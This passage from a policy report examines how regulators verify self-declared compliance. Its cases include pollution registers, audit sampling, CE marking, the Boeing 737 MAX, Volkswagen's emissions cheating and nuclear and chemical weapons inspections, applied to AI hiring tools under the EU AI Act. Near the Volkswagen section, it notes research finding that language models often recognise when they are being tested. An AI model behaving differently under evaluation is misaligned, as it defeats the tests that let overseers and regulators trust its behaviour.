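They also checked the first digits of the reported amounts. Under Benford's law, which holds for many sets of measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If the monitor readings for a chemical have more low first digits than high ones, the factories' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't, which suggests that they were inaccurate. But the test can't identify a dishonest factory, and guessing "500 pounds" every year would disturb the pattern as much as lying.

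Individual cases can be much worse. The Tonawanda Coke plant reported releasing 6,754 pounds of benzene, a carcinogen, in 2009, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The measured leak was 91 tons a year, almost 30 times as much, even after regulators had forced the company to fix the most obvious sources. Oil & Gas Watch, an environmental group's news service, reports that refineries had underestimated their benzene emissions by a factor of up to 28. ProPublica (2025) examined monitoring at 20 plants and found that emissions exceeded the companies' estimates at virtually all of them. The EPA acknowledged a "discrepancy" but hadn't determined its cause.

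Journalists and campaigners look for bad cases, so their examples don't give an average. The comparison is also difficult because a factory reports the weight of what it released, while a monitor measures the concentration in the air. To compare the two, someone has to model how the wind spreads the chemical and what other sources add. Padilla, Peters and colleagues (2024) found in *Ambient Measurements of Hazardous Air Pollutants in the United States* that measured levels routinely exceeded those in the models regulators use. Under-reporting would cause that, but so would a missing source or a poor model.

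Factories can also overstate their emissions. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate alarming emissions in Portland, then learned that the self-reported figures were wrong.

The EPA tries to catch errors by comparing the inventory with other filings, including waste manifests, the documents that accompany hazardous waste when it leaves a site. The haulier and the receiving site also sign the manifest, so it is closer to a wage report than to the factory's own estimate.

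Some factories don't report at all. A facility normally has to report only if it has at least ten full-time employees, handles enough of a listed chemical and has an industry code on the EPA's list. *Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes failures to report and wrong classification codes among the weaknesses of such registers. A factory with the wrong code can therefore drop out of the register before anyone checks its emissions, much as a vendor can avoid AI oversight by deciding that its product isn't AI.

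John Brehm and James Hamilton studied Minnesota companies that had failed to report their pollution and concluded in 1996 that ignorance explained more of the failures than evasion. The companies were mostly small polluters, so their absence barely changed the state's total. An AI authority can't assume that missing reports would matter as little, because a vendor with 50 employees can sell a tool that scores millions of applicants.

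### Relief for companies that report themselves

Since 1995 the EPA has also offered lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. Under the current terms, a company that finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. The agency can still demand the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

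The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explained in 1994 why such a discount needn't encourage violations. Suppose a vendor that breaks a rule has a 5% chance of being caught and fined €3 million, so its expected fine is €150,000. If it can report itself and pay €149,000 instead, it does slightly better by reporting. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, and the authority doesn't have to investigate.

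Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that companies using the EPA's policy mostly disclosed minor violations, such as faulty paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected or faced other enforcement. In 2011, they reported that companies that disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves went on to improve their compliance. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and companies that volunteer may already take the rules more seriously. Still, the findings suggest that penalty relief works best alongside inspections and can't replace them.

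The AI Act gives a provider little reason to report its own violations. Self-reporting earns no fixed reduction in the fine, and a provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine anyway by correcting it on time. A provider that misclassified its tool on purpose would be giving the authority evidence of intent. A guaranteed reduction for reporting before an investigation starts would help persuade deliberate violators to report, though the authority would have to keep the fine high enough for the reduction to matter.

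### How many random audits are enough

To estimate the rate of false declarations, an authority needs this number of random audits:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *p* is the expected rate of false declarations, *e* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To measure a rate of about 10% to within 3 percentage points, the authority needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 audits.

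The number of audits needed depends little on the size of the register, unless the register is small. The authority would need 384 audits for a million entries, 370 for 10,000 and 218 for 500. If an official can check an entry in three working days, 384 audits would keep about five people busy for a year. That seems affordable for the EU, though perhaps not for a single city.

If 100 audits find no false declarations, the false-declaration rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 audits would find none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A register of 10,000 entries would then contain about 300 false ones.

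Targeted audits can catch more false entries than random ones, but they don't show how common false entries are overall. Suppose 10% of all entries are false, and officials can identify a group of suspects in which 40% are. With 500 audits, they would find about 200 false entries among the suspects, but only about 50 if they chose entries at random. An authority that applied the 40% rate to the whole market would overstate the problem fourfold. If it audited only suspects, it would also miss any kind of evasion its officials hadn't thought of.

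Replacing some targeted checks with random ones only modestly reduces the number of false entries found. If officials check 100 entries chosen at random and 400 they consider suspicious, they find about 170 false entries, compared with 200 if all 500 are suspicious ones. The random checks also let them estimate the overall rate of false entries to within about 6 percentage points and test whether the entries they suspect are false more often than others.

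To estimate undeclared AI, officials would have to sample companies from a general business register, not entries from the EU database. If 2% of companies have an undeclared high-risk system, measuring that share to within one percentage point would take about 753 audits. Each audit would probably take longer than checking a database entry.

Auditors can also miss things, and the IRS corrects its tax figures for this. They can also disagree with each other. An official checking a risk class might overrule a vendor whose reading of the law was just as good. The five experts who split over the medical scan program couldn't have agreed on whether its maker had declared it falsely. An authority could have two officials classify each sampled system separately, without seeing the vendor's answer, and count a declaration as false only if both reject it. It should publish the disputed cases as a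 separate figure, since a large number of them would point to a problem with the law.

### Who could report on an AI system

The closest equivalent of a wage report for an employer's use of AI is the vendor's customer list. If the authority received these lists every year, it could write to customers that had declared nothing. The letters should work particularly well with employers that had failed to declare out of ignorance, because they would tell those employers what they had bought.

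But vendors have less reason than employers to report accurately. An employer can normally deduct wages from its taxable profit, and it loses that deduction if it leaves a worker's pay off the books. A vendor of hiring software gains nothing by naming its customers and may lose some of them. The vendor and the customer also both have less work if the tool is exempt. The law would have to make customer lists compulsory and punish omissions, and officials could check the lists against a random sample of employers' invoices.

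Cloud providers' records are more useful for checking a model's size than its purpose. An insurer could ask a company about its AI use before covering it against discrimination claims, and may be able to refuse a claim if the company lied. But most of what the insurer knows comes from the company. A company that wants a low premium has a reason to play down its AI use, as it does with the regulator.

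Even accurate third-party information may only shift misreporting to items that are harder to check. A 2017 study by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal looked at firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them it had evidence of higher sales than they had declared. The authority had much less independent evidence about their costs. Firms that amended their returns declared more sales, but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales, so they paid hardly any more tax.

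An employer could respond to a customer list in the same way. It could admit to having the ranking tool and then tell New York's officials that the score counts for only 35% of the decision. The vendor would know about the sale but probably not how much weight the employer gives the score.

### When the declaration is a legal judgement

A tax office can check a wage by comparing the amounts in two separate reports, but nobody can look up whether a CV tool performs a "narrow procedural task". If the vendor and its customer both call the task procedural, their agreement adds little evidence, because both may be relying on the vendor's marketing.

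Tax reporting also relies on self-classification. American employers withhold tax from employees but not from independent contractors, and the employer initially decides which a worker is. In its last comprehensive estimate, for 1984, the IRS found that 15% of employers had misclassified a total of 3.4 million workers as contractors. The figure is very old, but it shows that a company can avoid even a well-designed reporting system by choosing a different legal category.

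Either a worker or the company can ask the IRS to rule on whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. An AI authority could similarly let a vendor's customers request a ruling on a tool's risk class. The ruling would also help every other buyer of the same product.

Authorities could also ask a third party for the facts needed to judge whether a tool is high-risk, instead of asking for the judgement itself. For a hiring tool, an official could ask whether it gives each applicant a score, whether recruiters can sort by that score, and how many applications nobody opened. The vendor can answer most of these questions from its software and logs, and the employer can answer them separately, so both companies would have to give the same false answers to hide a ranking tool. An official would still have to decide what the answers mean in law.

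## What product certification and arms control show about self-declaration

The AI Act takes much of its structure from EU product law, which since the 1980s has let manufacturers declare their own products safe. Officials can buy toys and cars and test them, so self-declaration is easier to check for these products than for hiring software. Arms inspectors have worked on the harder problem of finding what a country left out of its declaration.

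### The CE mark

The CE mark on a toy or a phone charger is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements. For most products, the manufacturer itself identifies the laws that apply, tests the product, writes a technical file and signs the declaration. Riskier products also need a check by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess them, but vendors of hiring tools won't need this check.

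Consumer organisations still worry that shoppers mistake the CE mark for a certificate of quality, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025).

When authorities test products, many fail. Authorities from 13 countries collected radio-controlled toys and found faulty markings or documents on 61 of them, and 71 (81%) failed once laboratory results were included (European Commission, 2026). In a similar exercise, 91 of 173 electronic products (53%) failed (Mediaconnect, *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances*). Only 41 had problems with markings or documents, so at least 50 failed solely because of hazardous substances. In 2025, France's consumer authority checked more than 600 products from seven foreign online marketplaces, and 75% broke EU rules (Vimal, 2026, *France finds 75% of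 foreign marketplace products breach EU rules*).

These rates don't describe the average product. In CASP, the EU programme for joint testing, authorities jointly choose which products to test and have little reason to pick ones they trust. The failures also vary in severity, from a CE mark that rubs off to a dangerous defect.

An outside check doesn't prevent such failures either. Two-thirds of the gas appliances in another joint test failed (European Commission, 2026), although EU law requires a notified body to examine the design of every such appliance before sale. The notified bodies may have stopped worse designs from reaching the shops, but nobody can tell from these tests.

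Most self-declared products cause no known harm. The EU's rapid alert system carried a record 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a count of all the products on sale, but if there were a million models, which is probably too low, the alerts would cover less than 0.5% of them. The Commission's own evaluation judged the CE framework effective and efficient, though Eurovent, a trade association, notes that the study behind it could quantify few of the costs and benefits.

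This good record is partly due to the products, since a badly made desk lamp can do only limited damage. It may also be partly due to officials examining so few of them. Serious defects in ordinary products also tend to get noticed, because people complain when a charger catches fire. An applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool gets the same email as any other rejected applicant, and so may not know there is anything to complain about.

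Self-declaration also relies on authorities removing bad products afterwards, and these removals don't always last. In an EU sweep of childcare products sold online, reported by Spielwarenmesse, 16 had already been on the alert system, and some products reappeared after authorities had ordered them off the market.

### Diagnostic tests that lost self-declaration

Legislators who decide that too many products are self-declared can narrow the class, as they did with medical tests. Under a 1998 directive, only tests for home use and those on a short list, such as HIV tests, needed assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers could self-declare nearly everything else. The regulation that replaced the directive in May 2022 sorts tests into classes A to D by the harm a wrong result could do, and manufacturers can now self-declare only non-sterile tests in class A.

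The industry association MedTech Europe (2021) surveyed manufacturers and found that the share of tests needing an outside check by a notified body would rise from 8% to 78%, or from 3,302 tests to 24,346. If 3,302 was 8% of the total, then roughly 38,000 kinds of test had been on sale without an outside check.

The Covid-19 pandemic provided an unusually good check on some of them. The virus was too new to be on the list, so manufacturers could self-declare rapid tests for professional use. In 2021 Heinrich Scheiblauer and colleagues at the Paul Ehrlich Institute, a German government agency, compared 122 CE-marked rapid tests on the same set of samples. Ninety-six detected at least 75% of the samples with a high viral load, and 26 (21%) didn't. Most manufacturers had therefore sold a usable test, but hospitals couldn't tell which ones from the CE mark.

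This exposed a weakness in the old directive that the AI Act shares. A new use of AI, however dangerous, isn't high-risk under Annex III until the Commission adds it to the list.

Moving products out of self-declaration has been slow. By October 2022, the EU had only seven notified bodies for diagnostics, or one for every 3,500 tests that needed one, according to MedTech Europe (2023). In survey results from the same report, manufacturers expected to discontinue 17% of their tests, down from 22% a year earlier. The industry has an interest in gloomy forecasts, and some of those tests may have been obsolete. But the EU was concerned enough about shortages to extend the deadlines in 2024. According to BSI's *IVDR 26 May 2026 deadline approaching*, manufacturers of formerly self-declared class C tests then had until May 2026 just to apply for a certificate. If the EU required outside assessment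 of every hiring tool, it could face similar delays.

Manufacturers still choose the class first, and some choose wrongly. DNV, a notified body, reports in *IVDR classification* that it increasingly sees class C tests submitted as class B, but gives no rate. DNV can catch this mistake because both classes need review by a notified body. A manufacturer that wrongly puts a test in class A never sends DNV the file, and a vendor that decides its CV tool has no listed use avoids review in the same way.

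### The system that Boeing called routine

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of aircraft certification to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress required. Boeing employees therefore checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The plane entered service in 2017, and two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

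Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the plane's nose down when a sensor indicates the plane is pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change.

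After an 18-month investigation, the majority on the House of Representatives' transportation committee concluded that Boeing "failed to appropriately classify MCAS as a safety-critical system", Good Morning America reports. Boeing played down the fact that MCAS was a new system, which reduced both the FAA's scrutiny and the training that pilots would need. More training could cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed time in a simulator. Boeing's motive for under-classifying MCAS was much like that of a vendor who calls a ranking tool a formatter.

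The House Transportation Committee also blamed the regulator, citing "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report on Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The FAA could have examined any part of the plane, but its engineers had little reason to look closely at software that Boeing presented as an extension of an older system.

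Perfect compliance would not have been enough either. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, told reporters that the plane was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America.

Delegation has a reasonable defence. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer. It replied that its processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and it must check assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating the review of a critical feature.

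The FAA took over the final safety sign-off for each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do it again in alternate weeks. Officials can now see whether the planes Boeing signs off have more defects than the ones they sign off themselves.

### A car that recognised the test

Carmakers in the US test their own models for pollution and send the results to the EPA. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2015), a nonprofit research group, the EPA retested about 15% of vehicles in 2015 before certifying them, while EU authorities retested none.

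Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A test isn't hard to recognise, because a car on laboratory rollers drives for twenty minutes without turning a corner. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

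The ICCT exposed this without looking for fraud. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000, according to the slides of Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), to measure three diesels with portable equipment while driving. The researchers used set routes in California and drove one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on motorways, as ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these emissions of nitrogen oxides:

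| Car | On the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly route |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit in the California regulator's laboratory. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road and that the equipment wasn't reading too high.

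Even then, Volkswagen offered technical explanations for over a year. It admitted using the device in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Claburn (2015) reports that almost half a million cars in the United States had it.

Neither the carmakers' routine tests of used cars nor the EPA's own checks had found the problem. The cars would have kept passing more tests of that kind, because the software detected the test procedure. A much cheaper measurement under different conditions revealed the problem.

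The software was only one reason for the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 recent diesel cars, covering 6,400 km, and found average emissions of about seven times the European limit. Many carmakers had probably just designed their cars to pass the laboratory test. The EU began adding an on-road test for new models in 2017.

A vendor could similarly give an auditor a hiring tool with safer settings than its customers use. A language model may behave differently in tests even if its vendor is honest, since Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. An official can make a test harder to recognise by copying real inputs, but would still want to compare the results with logs from everyday operation.

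### Nuclear material that nobody declared

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declaration much as an accountant checks stock:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg and ends with 104 kg has 1 kg unaccounted for. Inspectors take their own measurements and use seals and cameras between visits. According to NTI's *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), they aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which could be enough for a bomb. If the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel, they aim to detect the loss within a month.

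This check is demanding, but it gets weaker as plants get bigger. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, ten times the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly developing nuclear weapons while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had exploited the IAEA's practice of inspecting only declared facilities and materials. NTI points out that the IAEA could in principle have demanded a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no information about where to look. An authority that needs "sufficient reason" to re-examine an exempted AI system has much the same problem.

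Inspectors gained much wider access after Iraq lost the war. The UN Security Council gave Iraq fifteen days to declare everything and let inspectors visit further sites that a UN commission chose, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*. By its own account, the IAEA still had to rely on other governments for its first leads on the secret programme.

The IAEA responded by trying to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each country can add to its existing agreement. Countries that accept it report on all parts of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can visit places with no declared material. The IAEA also began comparing declarations with outside information, such as satellite images and trade records, and taking swabs that can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium.

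Physical traces have exposed false declarations even where a government was uncooperative. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused a special inspection, and the IAEA's board found it in breach. The agency also found uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites first. It concluded from the particles that the locations had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s, according to a 2025 statement by the IAEA's director.

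South Africa's declaration is the main success. In 1993 the government announced that it had built nuclear weapons and secretly dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023). The declaration worked because the government wanted people to believe it, so it gave inspectors its production records and wide access, which let them compare the uranium it had enriched with the uranium it still had.

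The IAEA still distinguishes between the two kinds of assurance when it reports its results. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries with both agreements in force in 2024. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material. An AI authority could do the same with little effort by stating whether it had checked only the entries in its register or had also looked for systems missing from it.

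### Syria's missing chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stockpiles and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This has worked well for declared weapons. By 2023, members had destroyed every declared stockpile, as Britain's representative noted (Roper, in *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*).

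Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had declared and removed, and of its 27 declared production facilities. But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that inspectors had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects there are more than 100 others.

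After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta that killed hundreds of people. By August they had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports.

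Inspectors had known for over a decade that the declaration was wrong, and they had a laboratory, a treaty and the Security Council behind them, but they still needed insiders' documents to find the weapons. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member seems to have ever done so, probably because a fruitless search would be embarrassing and the other country might retaliate.

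### What an AI inspector has to work with

The cases differ in what officials could examine and in who controlled the measurements.

| Case | Object to examine | Agreed test | Access | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy with a CE mark | Anyone can buy one | Yes | Wide | Laboratory test |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | Weak on pilots' reactions | Wide | None before the crashes |
| Volkswagen diesel | Anyone can buy one | Yes, but recognisable | Wide | Road test |
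| Iraq's nuclear programme | Yes, but hidden | For declared material | Declared sites, until 1991 | Other governments' intelligence |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Yes, but hidden | Yes | Limited until the government fell | Samples and captured documents |
| CV tool in the EU | Software, often on the vendor's server | Hardly any | Files and data on request | Test applications |

The biggest gap for AI is probably the lack of an agreed test. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether a task is "narrow" and "procedural". European standards would help with accuracy and record-keeping, but most are overdue.

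AI also leaves nothing like uranium particles for an inspector to find. A company can copy a model without using anything up, so an inspector can't find undeclared models by comparing what came in with what went out, and deleting a model may leave no trace. The closest equivalent is computing time, because a data centre has a fixed number of chips. An official could add up the hours its owner has accounted for and ask about the rest. This could reveal a large undeclared training run, but a CV tool uses far too little computing to show up.

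In other ways software is easier to test than a car. An official with access to a CV tool might be able to run 10,000 invented applications through it in an afternoon, using different ones each time so that the vendor can't prepare. Officials may not have to announce themselves either, because EU market surveillance law, which also applies to AI systems, lets them acquire samples under a cover identity. An official could pose as a small employer, buy a subscription to a "formatter" and see whether it puts the best applicants at the top.

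An undercover purchase would closely resemble the road test that revealed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. It would work best for tools that anyone can buy online, because a vendor that sells only to large employers would probably want to meet a new customer, which could expose the undercover buyer.
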